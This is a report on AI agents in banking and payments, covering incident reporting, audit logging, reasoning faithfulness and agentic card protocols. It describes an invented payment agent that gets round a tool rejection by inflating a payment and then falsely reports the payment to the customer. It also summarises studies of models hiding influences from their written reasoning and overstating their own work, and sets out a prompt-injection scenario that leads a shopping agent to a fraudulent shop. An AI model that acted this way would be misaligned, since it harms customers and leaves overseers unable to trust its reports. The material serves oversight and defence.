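| The agent gives customers unsuitable guidance | Clients, products and business practices |

The two remaining types, which cover employment practices and damage to physical assets, will rarely apply. A loss like Knight's could go under either execution, where the Basel list includes the misoperation of a model or system, or system failures, which include software faults. The bigger problem is that one agent's losses can be spread across five types, so that no single total looks alarming. A bank should add its own label to every loss that involved an agent, so that it can total them.

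### One incident, several clocks

Incident-reporting rules differ mainly in which event starts the deadline. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires a bank to notify its regulator within four hours of classifying a technology incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. US banks must notify their main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. In the UK, a bank must tell its regulators immediately about anything that could seriously harm its customers or its reputation.

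A UK impact tolerance instead limits the disruption itself. The bank identifies its important services and sets the maximum disruption to each, including how long it may last. Since March 2025, UK rules have required the bank to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

Suppose a bank operates in all three places and its agent starts misdirecting payments at 9:00 on Tuesday 1 December. Staff notice at 9:40 and stop the agent at 9:45, but this also holds up thousands of business customers' payments. The bank classifies the incident as major under DORA at 13:00 and decides at 15:00 that the incident meets the US test. The bank has set an impact tolerance of 24 hours for business payments and files each report at the deadline.

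| Requirement | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK notice to regulators | Tuesday 9:40, awareness | Immediately |
| DORA initial notification | Tuesday 13:00, classification | Tuesday 17:00 |
| UK impact tolerance | Tuesday 9:45, payments held | Wednesday 9:45, to restore the service |
| US notice | Tuesday 15:00, determination | Thursday 3:00 |
| DORA intermediate report | Tuesday 17:00, initial notification | Friday 17:00 |
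| DORA final report | Friday 4 December, intermediate report | 4 January |

A bank gains little under DORA by putting off a decision, because the 24-hour backstop would still fall at 9:40 on Wednesday. The US rule has no such backstop, so a bank that decides slowly has longer to report, though an examiner may later ask why the decision took so long.

The incident might not be reportable everywhere. The US rule covers events that harm information systems or data and that materially disrupt, or are likely to disrupt, a bank's services to many customers, a major business line or the financial system. An agent that sent £270,000 to the wrong suppliers and caused no other disruption would probably not meet that test. DORA counts costs above €100,000 towards a major incident, but the incident normally also has to affect a critical service and meet a second threshold. In this example, the held payments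 matter more to whether the incident is reportable than the stolen or lost money does, so stopping the queue could make a modest loss reportable. Banks therefore have a reason to build a switch that stops one agent without stopping the whole payment queue.

Graham argues that nobody can judge an incident's severity in four hours from raw logs and a chat thread. He wants systems that show within minutes which customers were affected and whether the agent finished or abandoned its work. He has a commercial interest in this view, but a bank could get most of the same information from the stop control's list of open cases.

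### Closer scrutiny in October 2026

Supervisors have begun asking banks about these controls. In June, US examiners were asking about kill switches, who has authority to intervene, and how a bank would leave an AI vendor after a safety breach, according to The Standard's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Citing unnamed sources, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that by October the questions also covered whether banks use Chinese-developed models, use agents in cyber defence, and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

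In Europe, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. An executive at a large European bank told Anand and colleagues of worries that banks and markets could suffer major damage within six months. Regulators wanted backups fully separate from a bank's main systems but had not issued new binding rules, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 in *监管加紧围堵AI自主代理风险 银行金融稳定承压* (2026).

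Much of this concern is about attackers. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that someone in China had probably used AI agents to hack South Korean banks. The Bank of England's 2027 operational resilience stress test, which also centres on cyber incidents, will include threats from advanced AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A bank could do well in that test and still be slow to stop its own agent. Recovery plans are still useful for both problems, because staff have to restore the same services whether a criminal or a faulty model disrupted them.

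### When the model is no longer there

A bank can lose the model behind its agents without making any error. The supplier may retire the version, have an outage, or withdraw the model because of a safety problem. Suppliers usually give notice before retiring a version, so the bank has time to test a replacement, but it has no such time in an outage.

DORA requires banks to have exit strategies for critical functions, with alternatives already identified. It also requires contracts that provide for a transition period and give the bank audit rights. In Graham's experience, the standard terms for using a model mostly don't grant those rights. He also notes that the EU authorities' first list of critical technology suppliers, from November 2025, included Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses but no company that only makes models. Many banks reach a model through one of those clouds,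 so a bank with two model suppliers may still depend on a single cloud.

A backup model helps only if it has been tested with the bank's own tools and limits. The bank could check that the backup still works by running it on a small share of drafts every week. If many banks choose the same backup, they may all switch to it at the same time. Breeden wants authorities to treat disruption at several firms at once as more likely than before. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine arranged for its banks in 2022.

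The last fallback is for people to repair payments by hand. At BNY, validating a payment manually took five or six minutes. At that rate, a bank with 2,000 failed payments a day would need about 183 hours of work to repair each day's failures, or 26 people working seven hours each. If it has kept only eight trained staff, they can repair about 610 a day, so the backlog grows by nearly 1,400 a day and reaches more than 4,000 after three days.

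The bank can reduce the harm by ranking cases in advance, so that staff repair payments for wages and house purchases before routine invoices. It can also train staff from other teams. But eight people who have spent two years approving an agent's drafts may no longer be able to diagnose a failed payment in six minutes. The bank can test this by switching the agent off for a planned day and counting how many payments they repair.

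## The Post Office's Horizon records: showing who did what

After a bank stops a faulty agent, its staff have to work out from the records what the agent did and on whose authority, but those records can be misleading. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches, largely on evidence from an accounting system called Horizon, which showed money missing from their accounts.

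The Post Office introduced Horizon in 2000, and the technology company Fujitsu came to run it. Branch operators sued in Bates v Post Office, and Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court found in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on numerous occasions. Fujitsu's staff could also insert, edit or delete a branch's transactions without the operator's knowledge, and a witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look like the operator's own.

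Fujitsu could not show how often its staff had done this. It kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off. One role let staff do almost anything to a branch's data. They used it 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, and the trial produced very little detail about why.

A log is evidence of who acted only if it correctly identifies who made each entry. An operator could print her branch's transactions and still be unable to show that someone else had entered one of them.

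### A disputed £4,800 transfer

Suppose a customer of a UK bank disputes a £4,800 transfer. In a chat with the bank's agent, she had attached a builder's quote and typed "Please pay the deposit". The quote gives a price of £4,800 and a deposit of 10%, so the builder should have received £480. The agent sent £4,800 and told her it had paid the deposit.

The bank has to find out whether she asked for the larger sum, the agent misread the quote, somebody tampered with it, or an employee changed the payment. The table lists the records the bank needs for this. The details in it are invented.

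| Record | What it shows in this case | What stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's instruction, with time and login | She asked for "the deposit" and gave no amount | Whether she asked for £4,800 |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tools | The bank had updated the payment tool two days earlier | Whether a recent change caused the error, and which other payments it affected |
| Data the agent retrieved | The quote as the agent received it, with no hidden text | Whether the quote was wrong or an attacker had altered it |
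| Every tool call and response | The agent asked to pay £480, got an error, then asked to pay £4,800 | Whether the agent misread the quote or changed the amount later |
| Permission checks | The agent may pay up to £5,000, with an employee's approval for a new payee | Whether the agent exceeded its authority or the bank gave it too much |
| What the approver saw | The builder's name, account number and £4,800, but not the customer's message | Whether the employee overlooked the mistake or had no way to notice it |
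| Ledger entry and the payment network's confirmation | £4,800 left her account at 14:06 under the agent's login | Whether the money moved, when, and to which account |

The tool calls explain most of the error. The agent had read the quote correctly, but the updated payment tool rejected £480 with the message "amount must match invoice total", and the agent got past the rejection by raising the amount.

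Many systems would lose this evidence. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that agent tools rarely record retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable stages. A bank that kept only the successful call would probably conclude that the agent had misread the quote. It might then rewrite the agent's instructions and leave the faulty tool running. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes similar mistakes, in which operators retrain a model when the fault is in its memory.

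A single missing field can also make it impossible to tell whether the agent followed a rule. If the approval record has no time on it, nobody can tell whether the employee approved the payment before or after the money left, however many other events the bank has logged. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable and prove the point formally. A bank should therefore write down its rules first and check that the log has every field needed to test them.

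The records also need links between them. An investigator might ask why the agent called the payment tool, or where the figure of £4,800 came from. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) treats these as separate questions with different sources in the record. In this case, the call traces back to the customer's message, and the amount to the quote and the error message.

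*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested how much it matters how records are organised, using records of 44 runs by agents that develop trading strategies. A language model searched each record for specific evidence. When the files were ordered by stage and linked to each other, the model found all the evidence, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. The model found 43% of the evidence when the same files were in no order, and 28% when it had only the final files. The researchers could replay none of the decisions in either case.

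If an agent has a memory, the bank also has to log when the agent writes each note and which later actions read it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical trading agent that reads a false headline, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares two days later and again two days after that. The bank's agent might similarly store a note that this builder's deposit is £4,800, and the bank would need the log to find every payment the note affected. Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trading agent's decision, and none of the studies they reviewed kept all ten.

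### Why not run the agent again?

An agent may act differently on a second run, which is also a problem for validators. The model normally chooses each piece of text at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, so two runs can diverge at any word. Many vendors let customers turn this randomness down to zero, but small differences in how the vendor's computers do the arithmetic can still change a choice. The vendor may also have replaced the model since the first run. The bank's records will have changed too, since the builder is no longer a new payee and the customer's balance is £4,800 lower.

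In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) compared 2,957 runs on invented compliance and data-handling cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, attempted each of 50 data-handling cases three times. It reached the same decision every time on 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case it quarantined a faulty trade record in all three runs but asked for a human in only one. Other models sometimes called the same tools but reached different decisions. The 84% figure may overstate the model's consistency, because the test software filled in a default decision whenever it couldn't read the agent's answer.

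Rerunning the case a few times can also miss the mistake by chance. If the agent raises the amount in 10% of runs, ten reruns have a 35% chance of missing it (0.9¹⁰). The bank gets closer to the original conditions by giving the agent the saved tool responses instead of live data. But the agent may make a tool call it didn't make originally, so the bank has to decide in advance what the simulated tool should return.

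Reruns are more useful for testing what caused the mistake. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes changing one step and checking whether the outcome changes, because reading a transcript is an unreliable way to find the step that mattered. On one test of failed runs, the best transcript-reading method found the right step only about 14% of the time. For the builder's payment, the bank could run the case 100 times with the error message and 100 times without it, using a simulated payment tool that can't send money. If the agent asks for £4,800 in 60 of the runs with the message and in none of the others, the message very probably causes the mistake. The bank still needs the original tool calls to prove that the message appeared on the day.

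### Can the agent's reasoning explain what it did?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a bank can save this text if the vendor supplies it, though some vendors supply only a summary. The reasoning for the disputed payment might be "The quote states £4,800, so I will pay that amount", with no mention of the error message. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it states what led to the answer, so this example would be unfaithful.

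To test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer, researchers usually add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a bank that saves only what the customer sees would lose much of the evidence. The rates also depend on how the reasoning is judged, as three methods of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

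Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though much less often in the one test that measured it on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 4,834 pairs of questions, such as whether one river is south of another and then whether the second is south of the first. A model that tends to answer "no" to both, with a plausible argument each time, can't be reasoning consistently. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did it on 0.04%. The test counts only clear contradictions, so it would miss most of the failures that the hint tests detect.

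The most recent results suggest that models are more likely to leave an influence unmentioned when they can use it without written calculation. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When a hint simply stated an answer, every model followed it more often than chance, and often didn't say so. GPT-5.5 followed the hint without disclosing it 38 percentage points more often than expected by chance. When the models had to calculate the answer from the hint, most followed it without disclosure at close to the chance rate, because they had to do the calculation in writing.

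The agent's reasoning could easily omit an error message that led it to copy a figure from the quote, because such a message resembles the simple hints. The reasoning would be more likely to include an elaborate plan to split a payment into smaller ones. But agents may become less likely to reveal such plans, since OpenAI reported in *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

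Agents' reports of what they did are also incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some reports are also wrong, like the message telling the customer that the agent had paid the deposit. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 20,574 sessions with coding agents in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misbehaviour found.

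A bank should still save the reasoning, because it can suggest which cause to test first. But the bank shouldn't accept it as proof of that cause or give it to a customer as the explanation for a loss.

### Protecting the log from later changes

If the bank relies on its log, it has to be able to show that nobody has altered it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a common design called a hash chain, which uses digests, the short codes that also protect a payment at the approval gate. Each row stores a sequence number, the previous row's digest, and its own digest, which the software computes from the first two and the row's contents.

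Suppose row 5,012 records the agent's request for £4,800, and an employee later changes the amount to £480. The row no longer matches its digest. If the employee recomputes the digest, it no longer matches the old digest stored in row 5,013. Deleting row 5,012 leaves a gap in the sequence.

An administrator with full control of the database could recompute every later row as well. To detect this, the bank can regularly send the latest digest to an outside party or to storage that its administrators can't overwrite. A rewritten chain will then produce a digest that differs from the stored copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without such a copy, outsiders still have to trust the organisation that runs the log. These safeguards need not add much overhead. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. In tests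 by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, including a wrong name, so it would have preserved Horizon's false attributions. It also cannot reveal an action that nobody logged. The payment system should therefore write the record itself, using the login it has verified, rather than rely on the agent to report its own actions. It should record the actions of support staff and suppliers in the same way. If an engineer enters a payment on the agent's behalf, the log has to show the engineer's name.

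### Which record-keeping rules apply?

The SEC's Rule 17a-4 covers broker-dealers, so it applies to a bank's brokerage subsidiary but not to the bank's ordinary payments. Firms must keep most of the listed records for three or six years, depending on the type. They can store electronic records in a form nobody can overwrite or, since 2023, in a system that logs every change, its time and, where applicable, the person who made it, and that can recreate the original. The rule doesn't mention AI agents. A firm must keep a record of an order an agent places, but it must keep the agent's prompts and intermediate tool calls only if they fit an existing category, such as business communications.

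FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, warned in the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 oversight report that agents' complicated multi-step reasoning "can make outcomes difficult to trace or explain, complicating auditability". It added in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that supervision traditionally assumes. These remarks don't create new duties, but a brokerage should expect examiners to ask how it would trace an agent's trade.

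The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the companies that use the systems will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months, and banks will keep them with the documents that financial law already requires. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, which the law firm Cooley dates to 24 July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027, the same as for the Act's stop button. Like the stop-button rule, the logging duty would cover an agent that assesses individuals' loan applications but probably not one that only makes payments. Ren and colleagues note that separate EU rules require firms that use trading algorithms to keep records of their activity. Those rules could cover an agent on a bank's trading desk.

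Unlike those rules, UK payment law covers the £4,800 transfer. When a customer denies authorising a payment or says the bank made it incorrectly, the bank must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately. A record showing that somebody used the right login is not necessarily enough. UK money-laundering rules also require banks to keep enough information to reconstruct a transaction, generally until five years after the customer leaves.

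These duties apply to banks' payments whether or not an agent is involved. They don't mention model versions, failed tool calls or approval screens. A bank could therefore comply with the money-laundering rules by proving where the £4,800 went, and still be unable to explain why the agent sent it.

### How much should a bank keep, and for how long?

A complete record of the disputed transfer contains the customer's messages and the builder's bank details and full quote, which might mention that the work is to adapt a bathroom for a disabled relative. EU and UK data protection law requires the bank to keep personal data no longer than it needs to. People can also ask the bank to erase their data, although it may refuse if another law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim.

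Erasure is awkward in a hash chain because deleting a row breaks the chain. *aiAuthZ* solves this by encrypting the messages and documents and leaving the encrypted copy out of each row's digest. When the retention period ends, the software wipes the encrypted content and adds a row recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and the bank can still prove that the agent made a decision and what the outcome was.

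This is a good compromise, but the bank loses the evidence of why the agent acted. Short pieces of data also need extra protection. A payment has relatively few plausible amounts, so someone with only the digest could try them all until one matched. The software can prevent this by mixing a secret random value into the digest and wiping that value as well.

Storing the records need not be expensive. Suppose a bank's agents handle 100,000 cases a day and each case produces 2 MB of records. That is 200 GB a day, or 438 TB over six years. At a hypothetical price of 2p per gigabyte a month, storing all six years of records would cost £8,760 a month. Searching and securing the archive would cost much more, and a breach would expose far more information than account balances.

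The bank can reduce cost and privacy risk by keeping full records only when the agent changed something or tried to. If the agent only looked up a balance, the bank could delete the content after a few months and keep the list of tool calls. The full records should include failed attempts because the rejected £480 request was the most useful evidence in the builder's case.

The AI Act's minimum of six months for keeping records would be too short for payments. Customers in the EU and UK generally have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so the bank could delete its evidence seven months before a complaint arrives. The bank should also stop deleting records for a case as soon as the customer complains, because the dispute may outlast the retention period.

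## Card purchases by shopping agents: authentication and fraud checks

A bank can keep full records only for an agent it runs. When a customer's own agent buys something with a card, the records of the instruction and the search that led to the purchase are on another company's computers. The bank that issued the card has about a second to approve the payment, and it mostly sees the amount, the merchant and the card number. In 2025 and 2026, the card networks and Google published methods for giving the bank more information. These methods work well for identifying the agent and how much it may spend, but much less well for checking whether it bought what the customer wanted.

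### What the issuer can see

In an ordinary online purchase, the shopper types card details into the merchant's checkout page. The merchant's payment processor sends a request through the merchant's bank and a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card, called the issuer. The issuer checks the card, the available money and the risk of fraud, then sends its answer back by the same route.

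A card payment request names the merchant and its type of business but usually not the goods, so issuers usually could not tell whether a shopper was buying running shoes or a tent. They relied instead on evidence about the shopper. 3-D Secure can give the issuer details of the shopper's device and browser, and the issuer can ask the shopper to confirm the payment in the issuer's app.

When a shopping agent makes a purchase, the device may be a server in a data centre, and there may be nobody at the checkout to ask. If the agent works through the customer's own browser, everything looks normal, so the issuer may not detect the agent. Pape reports that Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his.

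The issuer also can't compare the purchase with the shopper's request. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), written after a banking conference in November.

### How do Visa and Mastercard recognise an agent?

Merchants have long blocked automated visitors, so an agent first has to gain access to the merchant's website. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay both have the agent sign its web requests. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen of Cloudflare, describes how the company, which carries traffic for many websites, checks the signatures.

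The agent's developer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key in the network's directory. Each request carries a signature, an expiry time, a number that the agent uses only once, and a tag showing whether the agent is browsing or paying. Cloudflare looks up the public key, rejects expired requests and repeated numbers, and verifies the signature. A bot that only uses a known agent's name will fail these checks, and so will a copy of an old request. Merchants can leave the checks to a company like Cloudflare and, according to Mastercard, need no new code.

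The second task is to keep the real card number away from the agent. Visa does this in five steps.

1. The shopper adds a card, proves her identity to the issuer, and creates a passkey, a login key that her phone stores and unlocks with her fingerprint or face.
2. Visa replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that only this agent can use.
3. The shopper picks a product and approves the purchase with her passkey. The agent sends Visa her instruction.
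4. The agent requests payment credentials for one amount at one merchant. Visa compares the request with the instruction and, under its current requirements, verifies the agent's signature too.
5. The agent enters the credentials at the checkout. When the merchant asks for payment, Visa compares that request with the credentials it issued.

A thief could do little with these credentials, but the instruction itself can be much looser. In Bank of America's *Initiate a Purchase Intent*, a guide for developers who use Visa's system, the required fields include a maximum amount, an expiry time and a description. The merchant's name, the quantity and the shopper's own words are optional. Software can check exactly whether a price is below the limit, but deciding whether a product fits a description takes judgement. The guide's sample instruction sets a limit of $10,000 and leaves the merchant blank.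 It is only a sample, but a shopper who approved something similar would have very little protection.

In Mastercard's Agent Pay, a verified agent enters a Dynamic Token Verification Code, which is formatted like ordinary card fields so that existing checkout forms accept it. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the shopper approved. When the shopper is absent, this record gives the merchant enough information to decide whether to ask for another confirmation, according to The Paypers. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* notes that no single participant sees the whole record. This is good for privacy, but the issuer doesn't see the whole record either.

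### Google's mandates, from request to payment

A mandate is a record, often digitally signed, of what a customer has authorised an agent to buy or pay. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the network, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider (the wallet or other service that supplies the card details). Either kind can be open, meaning it sets conditions for a later purchase, or closed, meaning it covers one final basket.

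If the shopper is present, she uses a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, to see the final basket and sign both closed mandates. AP2 requires this because its designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection and treat every agent as a potential attacker.

Suppose instead that she tells her agent on Monday to "buy running shoes for under €120 this week" and then stops monitoring it. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the process would run as follows.

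1. The agent turns her request into conditions, such as one pair from a list of products, three permitted shops, a maximum price and a Sunday deadline.
2. She approves the conditions on the trusted surface with her fingerprint, and it signs the open mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so no other software can use them.
3. On Thursday the agent finds a listed pair for €109, and the merchant signs the basket.
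4. The agent signs the closed mandates. Both contain a digest of the basket, so nobody can attach the payment to a different purchase.
5. The credential provider checks the amount, shop and date against the open payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
6. The merchant checks the goods against the open checkout mandate. Its processor checks the payment mandate again and requests the money.

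Under AP2, the merchant or its processor may add a signal telling the issuer that an agent was involved, but this isn't required, and a field for other risk information is also optional. The payment mandate in an earlier version of AP2 was designed to show the network and issuer whether an agent took part and whether the user was present. An issuer with doubts can still require the shopper to return and confirm the purchase through 3-D Secure.

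AP2 amounts are in cents, so "under €120" becomes a maximum of 11,999. The documentation defines the field as a whole number of cents but gives an example with a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. A program that treated 11,999 as euros would let the agent spend up to €11,999.

Repeat purchases are a more serious weakness. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the first attempt was rejected, but it allows the credential provider, network and processor to refuse a second attempt without requiring them to. A manipulated agent could therefore buy two pairs at €119 each on a €120 approval. The credential provider should always refuse the second purchase, because AP2 treats the agent as untrusted.

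### Three ways the shoes can arrive

In the purchase above, every check passes and the right shoes arrive. Now suppose the agent misreads a product page and tries to buy hiking shoes for €95. If the open checkout mandate lists acceptable products, the merchant's software will refuse the order because these shoes aren't on the list. Product codes can also include the size. But if the mandate limits only the price and the shop, the hiking shoes satisfy it, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the shopper sees it.

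A longer list gives better protection but leaves less for the agent to do, and people use an agent partly to avoid comparing products themselves. As a compromise, the agent can ask the shopper a few questions first. *Agents of Commerce* describes how, under AP2's first version, an agent buying running shoes would have asked the shopper for a maximum price, size and colour. A merchant can also require the shopper's confirmation when her request doesn't identify a specific product.

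In the third case, hidden text on a review page tells the agent to buy from a shop that criminals have set up. The shop takes €119 and sends nothing. The merchant's check doesn't help here, because the merchant is the attacker. The credential provider will stop the payment if the mandate names three other shops, but not if it allows any shop. If the agent reads the hidden text on Monday, before the shopper signs, it may add the fake shop to the list she approves.

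| Purchase | Merchant | Credential provider or network | Issuer | Shopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed running shoes, €109 | Goods match | Amount, shop and date match | Ordinary payment | Gets what she wanted |
| Hiking shoes, €95 | Can refuse if the mandate lists products | Nothing looks wrong | Ordinary payment | Notices on delivery |
| Fake shop, €119 | Is the attacker | Can refuse if the mandate lists shops | May distrust a new shop | Notices when nothing arrives |

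According to AP2's documentation, the conditions strictly limit the loss even when an agent chooses badly. They do limit the financial loss if somebody enforces the rule on repeat purchases. That may be enough for a €120 pair of shoes, but in another example in the documentation, an agent can spend up to $1,000 on two concert tickets.

### Does approval on Monday count on Thursday?

EU and UK rules normally require strong customer authentication for an online card payment. The issuer has to verify the payer by two independent factors of different kinds: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). The "dynamic linking" rule ties the approval code to one amount and payee, and requires the payer to see both.

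A shopper who approves the final basket with a passkey can meet both requirements, since her phone is one factor and her fingerprint is the other. The issuer remains responsible for the authentication, so it must have agreed to rely on the network's or wallet's passkey.

Monday's approval is harder to fit into the rules, because the shopper hasn't seen the final price or shop. Her signature is strong evidence that she consented to a purchase within her conditions, but authentication is a separate requirement. The table lists the main workarounds under the EU rules.

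| Route | What it allows | The €109 shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum amount | Authentication for a sum the bank holds when the final price is unknown | Arguably, if she names one shop and lets the bank hold €120 |
| Trusted payee | No check for shops on a list she keeps with her issuer | Yes, if she has already listed the shop |
| Low value | No check up to €30, within cumulative limits | Too expensive |
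| Low risk | No check up to €100, €250 or €500, if the payment firm's fraud rate is at most 0.13%, 0.06% or 0.01% | Only at 0.06% or below, with nothing unusual about the device or behaviour |
| Payment started by the merchant | One check when she gives a merchant permission to charge her later | Doubtful |

Merchant-initiated transactions are a poor fit for shopping agents, although they already support payments in the customer's absence. The customer authenticates once, and the merchant then takes later payments by itself. Visa requires these arrangements to begin with a transaction that the customer starts, and gives the example of an order the merchant fulfils when stock arrives. But a shopping agent acts for the shopper and chooses when to buy. An instruction to buy from any of three shops also isn't an agreement with one merchant. If banks labelled an agent's purchases as merchant-initiated,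 they would be using an exception meant for payments the merchant starts to avoid authenticating the shopper.

Advance approval alone therefore doesn't satisfy the rules when the shop hasn't been chosen yet. The bank can use an exemption if one applies, or the agent can ask the shopper again on Thursday. Asking again seems better for most purchases. It takes her a few seconds and gives her a chance to notice the hiking shoes, although she may miss a bargain that lasts only minutes.

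The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in June 2023 and the Parliament and Council provisionally agreed on in November 2025. Firms get a transition period, so the older directive still governs a purchase in December 2026. The Commission's draft would let both authentication factors be of the same kind if they are independent, and would confirm that merchant-initiated payments need authentication only when the customer sets them up. Neither change would settle whether a customer can authenticate a purchase before the shop is known.

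The UK's rules began as a copy of the EU's. The FCA has been revising them under a government plan to move the detail from legislation into the regulator's own, more flexible rules. Such rules could allow a bank to accept a mandate with tight limits if the bank showed that fraud stayed low. The FCA has promised "no new rules" for AI in general. Its chief data officer said so in April, when she announced that firms including Barclays and Lloyds would join live tests whose subjects include payments by agents (Rusu (2026), in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*).

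### Fraud models trained on people

An issuer's fraud model learns from past purchases which combinations of device, location, time and spending tend to indicate fraud. A purchase made at 3 a.m. from a data centre, with no pauses or mouse movements, used to be suspicious but is normal for a shopping agent.

Suppose one purchase in 1,000 is fraudulent, and that half of fraudulent purchases but only 1% of genuine ones come from data-centre IP addresses. About one in 21 purchases from those addresses is then fraudulent, so the address is a useful warning. If agents start making 10% of genuine purchases, all from data centres, the share falls to about one in 219. If the issuer keeps declining these payments, it will annoy many honest customers, and if it stops, it will miss more fraud.

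Many agents may also buy at the same time. If 5,000 shoppers have told their agents to buy the same shoes once the price drops below €120, the orders will arrive within minutes of a price cut. A fraud model might flag them as criminals using a batch of stolen cards. The model's training data can be wrong too. If staff record the hiking shoe purchase as fraud because the customer disputed it, the model will learn to treat ordinary purchases by agents as suspicious.

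Tokens tied to a particular agent help considerably with fraud checks if the issuer can recognise them. The issuer can then score purchases by registered agents separately, and a data-centre IP address becomes a useful warning again for all other purchases. But a separate fraud model for agents starts with little history, and disputes can take months to arrive, so the issuer should begin with low limits. It also needs to watch for faults that affect many customers at once, since many of their agents will use the same AI model.

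None of this helps with an agent that uses the customer's own browser and card number. In November 2026, JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with credit card details that its customers had given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). In its test with Mirakl, however, the bank lets agents pay with one-time stand-ins for the card number. The distinction is sensible because a one-time number limits what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do, whereas an ordinary card number works at almost any shop until the bank cancels it.

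### Chargebacks and the American Express promise

A chargeback takes the money back from the merchant after a customer disputes a payment. The issuer must cite a reason the network accepts, such as fraud, goods that never arrived or goods that weren't as described, and the merchant can contest it with evidence. If the shopper passed a 3-D Secure check, the issuer normally bears the cost of a fraud chargeback instead of the merchant. Whether an agent's purchase counts as authenticated can therefore determine which of them pays for fraud.

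The fake shop is a fairly simple case because the shoes never arrived. The hiking shoes fit none of these reasons well, because the shopper allowed the agent to pay and the shoes arrived as the merchant described them. Her best remedy is to return them. EU and UK law give her 14 days to cancel most online purchases, though she may have to pay the postage. That right doesn't cover tickets for a concert on a fixed date, so the $1,000 mistake would be much harder to reverse.

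An agent may accept a bad returns policy without telling the shopper. A new open standard, the Legal Context Protocol, records the terms an agent agrees to and pauses it before higher-risk choices until a person approves them, according to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026).

Signed mandates should make disputes easier to investigate. The payment mandate contains the digest of the basket, so the issuer can confirm that a checkout mandate belongs to the same purchase. But the issuer has to get the checkout mandate from the merchant or the shopping agent, and AP2 doesn't yet provide an automatic way to request it. AP2 also leaves the networks to decide who is liable.

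American Express has gone furthest in accepting some of the loss. In April 2026 it said it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error, and claimed to be the first among its peers to do so, according to Payments Dive. *The next generation of commerce*, from American Express, gives the terms of this future benefit.

- It covers US credit cards that American Express itself issues.
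- The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must have sent the company the purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The customer must first try to return the goods, where possible.

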